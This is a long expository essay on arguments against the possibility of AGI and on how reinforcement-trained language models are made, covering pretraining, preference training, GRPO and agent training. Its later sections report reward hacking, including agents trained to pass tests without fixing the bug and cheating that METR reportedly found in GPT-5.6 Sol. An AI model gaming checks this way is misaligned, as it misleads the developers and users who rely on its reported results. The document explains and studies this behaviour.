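According to the systems reply, the man is only part of a larger system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But one brain might run two systems that share very little, so the Chinese system could understand Chinese even if the man doesn't. Searle considers this possibility and replies that the Chinese system would know only which squiggle follows which, while the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers. That assumes what he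 set out to prove, that the Chinese system doesn't understand Chinese.

The story also makes the work sound much easier than it would be. A language model that uses 100 billion weights for each token needs about 200 billion arithmetic operations per token. A man doing one operation a second without sleeping would take over 6,000 years to produce one token. This gives us a reason to distrust our intuitions about what such a system would understand, but it doesn't refute Searle's argument, which is about what is possible in principle.

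The robot reply is that symbols could get their meaning from contact with the world. If the computer controlled a robot with cameras and arms, its symbol for "hamburger" would have a causal link to real hamburgers. Searle responds by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from a camera, and some of those he sends out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before. He adds that anyone who makes this reply concedes that understanding takes more than handling symbols. Supporters can accept that and still say that the robot as a whole understands, so the dispute returns to whether Searle's lack of understanding shows anything about the system he is part of.

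Searle's objection covers brain emulations too. He imagines a man opening and closing the valves of a network of water pipes that copies every synapse firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. He argues that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the pipes copy the pattern of the firings but lack the brain's power to cause mental states. Searle accepts that brains are machines that think, and that an artificial machine with the same causal powers would think too. But he doesn't identify those powers, so his theory can't be used to test whether a machine has them.

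Searle's argument is about understanding, so it matters only to definitions of general intelligence that require real understanding. He assumes that the room answers as well as a native speaker, so the example can't set a limit on what software can do. He accepts "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind, but rejects "strong AI", the claim that a computer with the right program literally has a mind. Some writers use "strong AI" differently, as in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, where it means that a machine with the same cognitive abilities as humans is possible. A system could meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, or score 100% on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, without being strong AI in Searle's sense.

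### Simulated thought

Feser applies Searle's distinction to current AI in his reply to Chen and colleagues. He defines intelligence as the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another. He considers skill in mathematics or language a consequence of intelligence rather than intelligence itself. He argues that an algorithm responds only to the physical properties of symbols. Because the letters "love" usually express the concept of love, a program that tracks the letters can write as though it had the concept, even though it doesn't.

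If responding only to physical properties rules out understanding in a computer, it seems to rule it out in a brain too, because neurons respond only to physical properties such as voltages and chemicals. Feser can accept this because he believes that the human intellect is not physical, but Searle can't, since he thinks that brains produce understanding. To defend the argument, anyone who agrees with Searle about brains needs to explain how they get from physical signals to meaning and why computers can't do the same.

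Imitation reasoning also differs from the stage magic Feser compares it to, because an illusionist's assistant doesn't really float, but a program that only imitates reasoning can still produce a valid proof. The computer check of the Riemann proof is just as reliable whether or not Claude understood any of the proof. Feser also suggests that programs reveal their lack of understanding when they make mistakes over subtle uses of words. One commenter on his article objects that people make such mistakes too. Feser would still call the result a simulation if better training removed these mistakes, so they can't be his main evidence.

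Feser denies that software can have real understanding and, unlike Searle, says outright that it lacks intelligence. If he is right, Chen and colleagues are wrong, and software cannot be AGI under any definition that requires genuine thought. His argument would not rule out AGI defined purely by performance.

### Dreyfus on skill and relevance

Dreyfus's objection is about performance. When he published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972, most AI programs relied on facts and rules that programmers had written by hand. His argument against them was roughly this:

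1. A rule-based program can use only what someone has stated explicitly.
2. In everyday life, almost any fact can matter, and which ones do depends on the situation.
3. A rule for choosing the relevant facts works only in some situations, so the program needs another rule to recognise those situations, and so on without end.
4. Skilled people avoid this regress because they usually see what matters without consulting rules.
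5. Therefore explicit rules can't reproduce ordinary human competence.

If the man in Searle's story ran out of the restaurant because the kitchen was on fire, a program with rules about burned hamburgers might infer that he disliked the food. Its programmer could add a rule about fires, but would then need others for false alarms, fire drills and flaming desserts.

Narrow tasks turned out to be easier than one might expect from this argument. A chess program beat Dreyfus in 1967. Thirty years later Deep Blue beat the world champion, mainly by examining about 200 million positions a second, a method very different from a grandmaster's. Dreyfus was much closer to the truth about common sense. Researchers on the Cyc project, which began in 1984, spent decades writing down everyday knowledge by hand, but the resulting system never came close to an ordinary person's grasp of what matters in a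 new situation.

Systems that learn avoid the regress because the first premise isn't true of them. A language model runs on exact rules of arithmetic, none of which are about restaurants or fires. It learned about restaurants in training, without anyone having to state that knowledge. Turing drew a similar distinction in 1950 between rules of conduct, such as stopping at red lights, which a person can consciously follow, and laws of behaviour, which describe how a body works whether or not the person knows them. A person or a program can obey laws of behaviour without having a rule for every situation.

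In 1988 Dreyfus and his brother Stuart raised a different problem for neural networks. Any set of examples fits many general patterns, and a network may learn one that no person would have chosen. They later told a story, possibly a legend, about a network that seemed to have learned to spot tanks in photographs of forests. It failed on new photographs because it had instead learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. The brothers suspected that a network would generalise as people do only if it had a brain, body and needs similar to a person's.

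Language models are evidence against the strongest form of that suspicion, because they have learned from text alone a great deal about what people find relevant. But the Dreyfus brothers would have expected the uneven performance that Mitchell describes. If such failures persist, they will be evidence that language models don't meet definitions that require broad, reliable competence, including OpenAI's charter and Legg's minimal AGI, or Chollet's, which requires efficient learning of new skills. This remaining objection is about particular ways of training a network, so it bears more on whether language models will lead to AGI than on whether any software could.

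## Objections from complexity and from the difficulty of learning

A program that learns from examples doesn't need anyone to write its rules, so it escapes Dreyfus's regress. But some critics doubt that learning can produce human-level intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings are too complex for any model humans could obtain, including one a network learns from data. A group of cognitive scientists argues that learning to behave like a human would take an astronomical amount of computation, and the AI researcher Tim Dettmers argues that computer chips are running out of room to improve. These objections concern practical feasibility and apply to software in general as well as to language models. None of these critics denies that the mind is physical.

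### The argument from complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith contrast "logic systems", whose behaviour explicit equations can capture, with complex systems. Complex systems evolve, exchange energy with their surroundings, behave differently in different contexts and have no stable set of possible states. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human intelligence is the behaviour of a complex system, namely a living person in a natural and social environment.
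2. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
3. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
4. A program can therefore reproduce a person's intelligence only if someone has an adequate model of the person and the environment.
5. Nobody can obtain such a model, so no program will ever have general intelligence.

Faster computers wouldn't help, because they would only run the same inadequate models faster. Landgrebe and Smith accept that partial models exist and count language models as good models of most syntax, but they think intelligence requires the whole system.

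The mathematical core of their case is ergodicity. A process is ergodic, for a given quantity, if the average over a long time in one case equals the average over many cases at once. Dice are an example: rolling one fair die a million times and rolling a million fair dice once both give an average close to 3.5. For a quantity X that changes over time, the condition is:

lim (T→∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X]

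The left side is the average over time in a single case, and E[X] is the average over all possible cases. In a non-ergodic process the two differ, or the average over time never converges, so what an observer sees depends on the path the process takes.

Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player tosses a fair coin. Heads multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5, and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The average over many players grows by 5% a round:

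½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

But a typical player gets about as many heads as tails, and one of each multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The growth factor per round is the square root of 0.9, or about 0.949, so a typical player loses about 5% a round. If many players each started with $100 and played 100 rounds, the expected wealth per player would be about $13,150. The median player would have about 52 cents, and only about 14% of players would be ahead. A few extremely lucky players account for the high average.

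The gamble shows that an average over many people can poorly predict one person's future, but not that non-ergodic processes are hard to model. A program could learn the two multipliers and the odds from a short record of past rounds, and its model would also be correct for later rounds, even at levels of wealth absent from the record. Landgrebe and Smith grant that the example doesn't carry over to real complex systems, which they think lack recurrent patterns. Their argument therefore depends on the claim that such patterns are missing, rather than on non-ergodicity. Human life has many recurrent patterns, from grammar to the way objects fall, so they would need to show that these patterns are absent where intelligence requires them.

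### Training data and new situations

Machine learning normally assumes that the future will resemble the training data. A developer measures a model's average error on n examples:

average error = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to example i, yᵢ is the right answer, and ℓ measures how far apart they are. This average estimates future error well only if future examples come from the same distribution as the sample. Landgrebe and Smith argue that they never will, because a non-ergodic world keeps producing situations that the training data lacked. For example, a model trained to predict restaurant bookings from records up to 2019 would have failed badly in spring 2020.

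They are right that the guarantee disappears, but a system may still do well without one, and people have no guarantee either. How well a system copes with change depends on what it has learned. A model that had learned only that Fridays are busy would have been useless in a pandemic, while one that had also learned how people behave when they fear infection might have coped. No theorem about averages can establish in advance how well a model will cope, but developers can find out by testing it on new situations.

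Landgrebe and Smith also object that a neural network computes a fixed function, whereas the right response to a situation keeps changing. But a fixed function can take recent history as part of its input. For example, a language model with unchanged weights can answer the same question differently when its input includes the day's news.

Landgrebe and Smith deny that anyone could obtain a brain's starting state. They also answer Deutsch's principle by arguing that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one path of a non-ergodic system and would not predict an open environment. But people can't predict their environment either, and a simulated brain that coped with the world as well as the original would have human-level intelligence.

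### Whether acting well requires a complete model

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), the computer scientist William Rapaport replied to the book in which Landgrebe and Smith first made their case. He separates the claim that no known mathematics can model complex systems from the claim that no mathematics ever could. Our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined the calculus that their descendants invented. Landgrebe and Smith compare their thesis to Turing's proof that no program can work out, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. But Turing derived a contradiction from the assumption that such a program exists, and Rapaport finds no comparable derivation in the book. Landgrebe and Smith also write that leading figures have ruled out the necessary revolution in mathematics, citing the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport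 observes that this is an appeal to authority.

Rapaport is right that "mathematically impossible" is too strong, but a practical obstacle can be permanent too. His more important objection is that AGI doesn't need a perfect model, because a program only has to perform within the wide range of human ability. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the reliability of a mathematical proof, which no human driver has. Rapaport also uses the physicist Frank Wilczek's example of a hot-air balloonist, who doesn't need to know the position of every atom of gas in the balloon. A model is useful partly because it leaves things out, since anyone who attended to everything would never act.

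In their book, Landgrebe and Smith claim that even approximate models of complex systems must fail, because their predictions diverge exponentially from reality. This reads more naturally as a description of chaos, in which small errors grow quickly, than as a claim about how much computation the modelling needs, which is how Rapaport takes it. An error that doubles every second grows about a thousandfold in ten seconds, which ruins a plan carried out without checking the results. But checking and correcting the error every half-second keeps it from growing by more than about 41% between corrections. A thermostat similarly keeps a room at 20°C without forecasting the weather.

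Feedback works only if mistakes show up early enough to correct. A general who sends an army down the wrong valley may find out too late. Decisions like this call for foresight, but human generals also make them with partial models and often get them wrong.

Brains are the best evidence that acting well doesn't require predicting the whole system. Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as the ability to respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and they agree that brains can do this. Since they are materialists, they must think that a physical system can do it without containing a complete model of itself or its surroundings. Evolution produced the brain without a mathematical model of it. They therefore need to explain why evolution and upbringing can produce such a system but training a program can't. The premise that computers run only mathematical models doesn't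 explain this, because a program that acts intelligently need not be a model of a person, even though every program is a mathematical object.

One reason they offer is that much of human intelligence is practical and unconscious, and that suitable training data for it could never exist. Text does leave out a lot, such as how a screw feels just before its thread strips. But sensors on a hand or a robot can record forces and movements, and a robot can also collect data by trying things itself. Getting enough of this data may be slow and expensive, but that doesn't make it impossible.

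Rapaport's reply supports the possibility of AGI but not today's route to it. He likens Landgrebe and Smith to people who conclude that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough. In 2024 he thought language models only appeared to understand, and he favoured combining machine learning with explicit reasoning about common sense.

### Benchmarks and problems with no known answer

Landgrebe and Smith argue that training data often contains the test questions, so high scores can come from memory. In the OpenAI audit of a software-repair benchmark, models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions without working them out. Another study hid one of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions, and some commercial models guessed the missing option, which would be difficult for a model that had never seen the questions. On SWE-bench Pro, a newer software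 test that uses private code to prevent such leaks, leading models scored about 23% at its release in 2025, while comparable models scored over 70% on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the newer tasks were also longer and harder, which explains part of the gap.

Their general diagnosis is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, some companies privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and published only the best result.

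Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines won't be able to cope with sequences of tokens that are absent from their training data. Six weeks after the date on their essay, Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof wasn't in any training data, so memorisation can't explain the result. The model may well have combined techniques it had read about, as mathematicians do, but nobody had found that combination since the hypothesis was posed in 1859.

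Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics is a logic system with fixed rules and a mechanical check, so success in it is weak evidence of ability in conversation or business. This reply limits what the proofs show, but it also means giving up their prediction about unfamiliar sequences of tokens. The main issue would then be reliability in changing conditions, where the evidence is more favourable to them. Agents do much worse on real office work than on tasks that a program can score. Landgrebe and Smith consider language models very effective in software engineering, provided people carefully review the output. Their evidence fits a system that often handles new problems but still needs a supervisor, and many such systems have improved with further development.

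### A theorem about learning from human behaviour

Landgrebe and Smith have no proof that learning must fail, but van Rooij, Guest and colleagues believe they give one in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They accept that human thought may be a form of computation, but deny that anyone could reproduce it by machine learning in a realistic amount of time.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many examples of human behaviour as she likes. Each example pairs a situation s, written as a string of up to n bits, with a behaviour b that a person might show in it. The examples come from a distribution D. Her problem, "AI-by-Learning", is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, whose behaviour is slightly more human-like than chance:

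Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| ÷ |B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that a human might show in situation s. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. If two of ten possible behaviours are human-like, random choice succeeds 20% of the time. With n = 100 and a margin of 1/n², Dr. Ingenia's program has to succeed only 20.01% of the time.

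She also has error-free data, access to any learning method that anyone will ever invent, and a guarantee that a suitable program exists. She only needs a non-negligible chance of finding it.

According to the theorem, AI-by-Learning is nevertheless intractable, meaning that no method can solve it in time that grows only as a fixed power of n. When n is 100, a fixed power such as n³ is a million, while an exponential such as 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. Like most results of this kind, the theorem rests on the widely believed but unproved assumption that certain famous problems have no efficient solution.

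The proof starts from another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies strings of bits, each with a label of 0 or 1, and promises that one of two things is true. Either a short, efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to say which. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved a result from which it follows that this is intractable. The rest of the argument goes like this:

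1. Suppose that some method M solves AI-by-Learning efficiently.
2. Give M the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours".
3. Test the program that M produces on fresh strings. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, then a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, then almost certainly no perfect program exists.
5. This procedure solves Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, which is impossible, so M can't exist.

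Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which may look human but will behave differently from people in exponentially many situations. They also reject building each mental ability separately and then joining the parts, because if that were practical, it would be an efficient way to solve the whole problem, and the theorem rules out any efficient solution.

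### Why the worst case may not matter

The weak step in the proof is the one that gives M the strings and labels. Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that these strings and labels need not have anything to do with people. The proof works only if M can learn from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, so the theorem shows that no efficient method can learn every such distribution. To show that AGI is infeasible, it would have to show that no efficient method can learn the particular distribution that human behaviour follows.

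An intractable problem can have easy cases. Finding the shortest route through a set of towns is intractable in general but trivial if all the towns lie along one straight road. Human behaviour has a lot of structure that a learner can use. Chess players make legal moves, speakers mostly follow grammar, and natural images contain edges that form shapes, which form objects. Guerzhoy's example of a distribution with no usable structure is a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that the output looks random, and nobody has shown that ordinary human behaviour resembles this.

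He also shows that the same reasoning would rule out tasks that programs can already learn. The proof does not depend on the behaviours being human, so one could replace them with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and "prove" that no program can learn to classify the photographs. Neural networks have classified them well since 2012. The same argument would also "prove" that no program can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

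Van Rooij and colleagues say that the real problem must be at least as hard as Dr. Ingenia's, because her conditions are ideal. But they also require her method to work on any distribution, which makes her problem harder than the real one in that respect. The theorem therefore sets no minimum on how hard it is to learn from people.

They could try to repair the proof by arguing that human behaviour includes hard cases, since a person with pen and paper can carry out almost any algorithm, including encryption. Guerzhoy replies that the data might include the intermediate steps, which would make learning much easier. If the data left out both the steps and the secret key, neither a program nor a human observer could learn to predict the encrypted messages.

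Their very low standard also makes their conclusion about existing systems hard to believe. A typical language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands or more, and it matches the human writer's choice far more often than chance would. This success counts against the claim that present systems fail to beat chance at human-like behaviour, though no single model can refute a theorem about how computing time grows. General intelligence also doesn't require imitating people. The best chess programs win with moves that few people would choose.

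Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that a program can learn general intelligence. The No Free Lunch theorems show that no learner beats the others across all possible problems, so success depends on an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some patterns over others. Convolutional neural networks, for example, suit images because they detect the same small features everywhere in a picture. Nobody knows whether developers will find biases that suit general intelligence. Guerzhoy and van Rooij's group therefore agree that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable.

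### Limits of computing hardware

Even a method that learns efficiently needs computers, and in December 2025 Tim Dettmers argued from the physics of those computers in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. Dettmers, who works at the research institute Ai2, specialises in making AI models run with less memory and computing power. In a passage reproduced in *Quoting Tim Dettmers* (2025), he complains that people discuss AGI and scaling as abstract ideas and forget that "computation is physical".

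Part of his case is that moving data takes time and energy. A processor keeps most of its data in memory chips outside the circuits that do the arithmetic, and fetching a number can take far more of both than multiplying it. For example, a language model with 100 billion weights of one byte each might run on a Blackwell Ultra chip, which reads 8 trillion bytes a second. To produce one token for a single user, the chip has to read every weight, which takes 12.5 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes less than a tenth of a millisecond, so the arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99% of the time, and making them faster would hardly help that user. Operators reduce the waste by serving many users at once, so that each reading of the weights produces many tokens.

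In *The End of GPU Scaling?*, a January 2026 FirstMark podcast, Dettmers combined this point with an argument about diminishing returns. Each improvement in AI takes a larger increase in computation than the last, which developers can afford as long as chips keep getting much better. Dettmers thinks that GPUs, the processors on which most AI runs, will no longer improve meaningfully, so the cost of further progress will rise steeply.

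His opponent on the podcast was Dan Fu of Together AI, a company that rents out computing power for AI. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises Fu's reply that large training runs often use only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could perform, and that the share is often in single digits when a finished model answers users. Perfect use would therefore make training up to five times as efficient, and a chip at 5% could do 20 times as much, but developers can make these gains only once.

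Fu also argued that the models of 2025 were little evidence of what the newest hardware could do, because developers had trained them on older chips. Later results support him. According to Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, OpenAI trained Astra on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Astra's test results were well above those of earlier models, so progress had not stopped by September 2026.

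Dettmers has been too pessimistic before. *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near*, a LessWrong forum discussion, quotes a forecast he made years earlier that chips would reach hard physical limits "within a couple of years" and that models would not improve much further, but they have improved enormously since then. He also doesn't think AI is useless. In January 2026, his *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* presented a family of open coding agents that his institute was releasing.

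Hardware can still slow progress. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* cites the philosopher Toby Ord's analysis that more than two-thirds of the improvement in "reasoning" models came from letting them work longer before answering. Developers can't keep multiplying this time without more and faster chips, and the chip supply grows much more slowly.

A slowdown does not show that AGI "will not happen". To show that AGI is physically out of reach, Dettmers would need to show that every possible human-level program needs more computation than people could ever provide. The brain's computation does not set that minimum, because a program might get the same result with far fewer steps. On Carlsmith's central estimate, a single modern chip already does as much arithmetic per second as a human brain needs. Even if chips never improved again, people could build more of them.

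Cost matters more to the effects of AGI than to whether it can be built. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* considers a case in which a human-level program needs 10,000 high-end GPUs to control one robot. At one kilowatt per GPU and ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity alone would cost $1,000 an hour. Such a program could meet a definition based on mental abilities, like the one by Hendrycks and colleagues. A laboratory might pay for it to work on a cancer drug, but no restaurant would use it to wait on tables, and it would take over very little of the economically valuable work by which OpenAI's charter defines AGI.

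## How reinforcement-trained language models are made

The objections about complexity, learning and hardware apply to all software, but whether language models will lead to AGI also depends partly on what their training does to them. Developers first train a network to predict text, then to follow instructions and give answers that people like. After that, they reward it for solving problems that a program can check and for completing tasks with tools. Each stage starts from the weights that the previous one produced. The most detailed recent accounts come from developers of open models, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish much less about their training.

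### Pretraining

Pretraining adjusts the weights to reduce the model's average loss over a text of T tokens:

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summing over t from 1 to T

Here xₜ is the actual token at position t, and p is the probability the model assigned to it based on the earlier tokens. If the model assigns "Canberra" a probability of 0.25 after "The capital of Australia is", its loss on that token is 1.39. If training raises the probability to 0.8, the loss falls to 0.22. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct prediction is always the next token in the text.

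*K2-Horizon* (2026), an unusually complete report on six open models from a university in Abu Dhabi, says that pretraining gives a model most of its knowledge and uses most of the computing power. The largest of the six trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific literature. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need over 80,000 years to read it all. The team's pretraining data includes about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic (software-generated) text, such as solutions to mathematics problems and rewritten documents.

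Many developers now add a stage called mid-training, which keeps the same loss but uses more carefully chosen data. For K2-Horizon, this stage covered another 1.9 trillion tokens. It raised the amount of text the model could process at once from about 8,000 tokens to 512,000, and it introduced records of agents using tools.

### Demonstrations and preferences

A pretrained model continues text, which is not the same as being helpful. If someone types a question, the model may continue with more questions, as if it were completing an exam paper. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI dealt with this in InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT:

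1. About 40 contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and OpenAI trained its model GPT-3 to predict those responses. This step, which used about 13,000 prompts, is called instruction tuning or supervised fine-tuning.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to the same prompt, for 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any response a score.
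3. The first model answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model turns the scores r of two responses, A and B, into a prediction about people:

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If A scores one point more than B, the predicted probability that a contractor prefers A is 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the contractors' actual choices as probable as possible, much as pretraining does with tokens. People preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT model, which was trained with this method, to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

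This method's weakness is that the reward model only approximates human judgement. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Reinforcement learning also tends to find answers that get a high score without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. To limit this, OpenAI penalised the model for moving too far from the version trained on demonstrations. It also mixed in some ordinary text prediction, because without it the model got worse at some standard language tests.

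### Rewards from a checking program

For some tasks, a program can do the scoring. It can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run code against tests. *Tulu 3* (2024) named training on such scores reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), although others had already used the method for mathematics. According to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), RLVR became the new major stage of training in 2025.

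The best-known version is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and made famous with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each problem, the training software does the following:

1. It has the model write a group of G separate answers. They differ because the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities.
2. It checks each answer and gives it a reward r, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
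3. It calculates each answer's advantage, which measures how much better it did than the group's average.
4. It adjusts the weights to make the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely, and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely.

The advantage of answer i is:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) ÷ std(r₁, …, r_G)

If the model answers a problem eight times and gets it right twice, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. Each correct answer gets three times the weight of a wrong one because wrong answers are three times as common. An older method, PPO, uses another network, often about as large as the model, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO does without that network by using the group's mean reward.

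Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so training makes a pointless detour in a correct answer more likely and a good step in a wrong answer less likely. Over many problems these errors tend to average out, since good steps appear more often in correct answers than in wrong ones.

To keep any single update from changing the model too much, GRPO maximises this quantity for each token, averaged over the group:

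min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

Here ρ is the token's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" keeps that ratio between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, raising the probability of a token in a correct answer from 0.10 to 0.12 increases the quantity, but raising it further doesn't. DeepSeek also subtracted a penalty for drifting from an earlier version of the model. The Chinese company Zhipu AI dropped this penalty to speed up learning in the model described in *GLM-5* (2026).

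### Why the difficulty of problems matters

If all eight answers are wrong, every reward is 0, and so are the average and the standard deviation. The formula then divides zero by zero, and the software treats the advantages as zero. The model learns nothing from the problem, although it took as much computation as any other. The same happens if all eight answers are right.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that the strength of an update is proportional to the standard deviation of the rewards. For k correct answers out of G it is:

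σ = √(k(G − k)) ÷ G

This is 0.33 for one correct answer in eight, 0.43 for two and 0.5 for four, the maximum. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that the whole group gets the same reward is pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. One could also keep sampling until the group contains both a success and a failure. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that this takes 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 attempts on average. The two formulas give these results:

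| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that eight attempts teach nothing | Average attempts needed for a success and a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 3 |
| 10% | 43% | 10 |
| 5% | 66% | 20 |
| 1% | 92% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 1,000 |

Many real problems have success rates near the extremes. Bay and Yearick applied the first formula to 215,608 mathematics problems, using the success rates of a small open model. With groups of eight, the model would have learned nothing from 44% of the problems, and even with groups of 64 it would have learned nothing from 17%.

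Developers therefore have to choose problems that suit the model's current ability, and change them as it improves. *DAPO* (2025) discards problems if the sampled answers are all right or all wrong, and samples more problems until the batch is full. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that this favours problems of medium difficulty, and gives harder problems more attempts instead. For GLM-5, Zhipu selected mathematics and science problems that its previous model rarely or never solved but that stronger models from other companies could solve, and sampled 32 answers to each.

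More attempts don't fully solve the problem. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) proves that, on problems a model usually fails, discarding the uniform groups strengthens the push away from wrong answers more than the push towards right ones. The model then learns mostly to avoid mistakes it has already made, though there are usually many others it could still make. If no attempt ever succeeds, a reward for correct answers gives the model nothing to learn from, which is one reason researchers disagree about whether this training can create new abilities.

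### How long reasoning arises

DeepSeek trained its experimental model R1-Zero to test what rewards could do without demonstrations. It started with a pretrained model and told it to write out its reasoning before answering. It rewarded the model only for correct final answers and for following the required format. Over 10,400 training steps, each with 512 answers, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

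Its answers also grew much longer, although the training did not reward length. This was probably because answers in which the model happened to check a step or try a second method were correct more often. GRPO then made everything in those answers more likely, including the checking, so the model checked its work more in the next round. At one point in training, the model suddenly began to write "wait" much more often when reconsidering its work. It had probably learned such habits in pretraining, since people also write "wait" when they notice a mistake, and the rewards made them frequent.

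Written reasoning helps because a language model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for each token, however hard the question is. Writing 10,000 tokens before answering therefore gives it thousands of times as much computation as answering at once. The text also stores intermediate results. To multiply 47 by 86, a model can write that 47 × 80 is 3,760 and 47 × 6 is 282, then add the two numbers to get 4,042. It can also correct an error in an earlier step and use the new figure in the next one.

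Another way to use extra computation is to have the model answer the same question several times and take the most common answer. With 16 answers per question, this raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 77.9% to 86.7%. This method helps when the model's wrong answers differ from one another, but not when it usually makes the same mistake on a question.

More reasoning costs more and takes longer, so developers let users choose how much the model does. DeepSeek's newer model has three settings, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The company trained them with different length penalties. In its tests, the model could use up to 8,000 tokens at the lowest setting and 384,000 at the highest.

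### Training agents

Developers train agents by the same method, except that the model acts in an environment instead of writing a single answer. If the task is to fix a bug in a real program, the training software copies the program's files into a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the model's commands from affecting anything outside. The model works there in the usual loop of commands and results. When it stops, the software runs tests that failed because of the bug and gives a reward of 1 if they now pass. The software repeats the task in several fresh sandboxes and compares the rewards, as it would for eight answers to a mathematics problem.

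Other environments contain a web browser, a search engine or a simulated customer. *Kimi K2* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes training in real and artificial environments. GLM-5 trained on more than 10,000 software-engineering and command-line tasks, and on multi-step searches. One of DeepSeek's computer clusters can run hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once.

Tool use requires some changes to the method. An agent's record contains text that the model did not write, such as error messages and web pages, so Zhipu trained GLM-5 only on the tokens it generated itself. For agent training, Zhipu also subtracted the group's average reward from each reward without dividing by the standard deviation. In the example with two successes in eight, the advantage would be +0.75 for each success and −0.25 for each failure.

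The tasks also take very different amounts of time. If training had to wait for every attempt to finish, expensive chips would sit idle while the slowest attempt ran. Zhipu therefore generates attempts on one set of processors and updates the weights on another. As a result, some attempts come from a slightly outdated version of the model, and the software has to limit their influence on the updates.

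An agent may take hundreds of actions before it gets a single reward, which makes it harder to tell which ones helped. Training also reinforces whatever passes the check, so if an agent can pass the tests without fixing the bug, it will become more likely to do that too. This may help explain the cheating that METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What has changed since DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek needed more than RLVR to make R1, the model it released for general use. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore began R1's training with thousands of readable examples and added a reward for keeping to one language, though this reward made the model slightly less accurate. It later fine-tuned the model on a wider range of tasks, including writing, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning. It used rewards for helpfulness and safety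 only in the last 400 of that round's 1,700 steps, because using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

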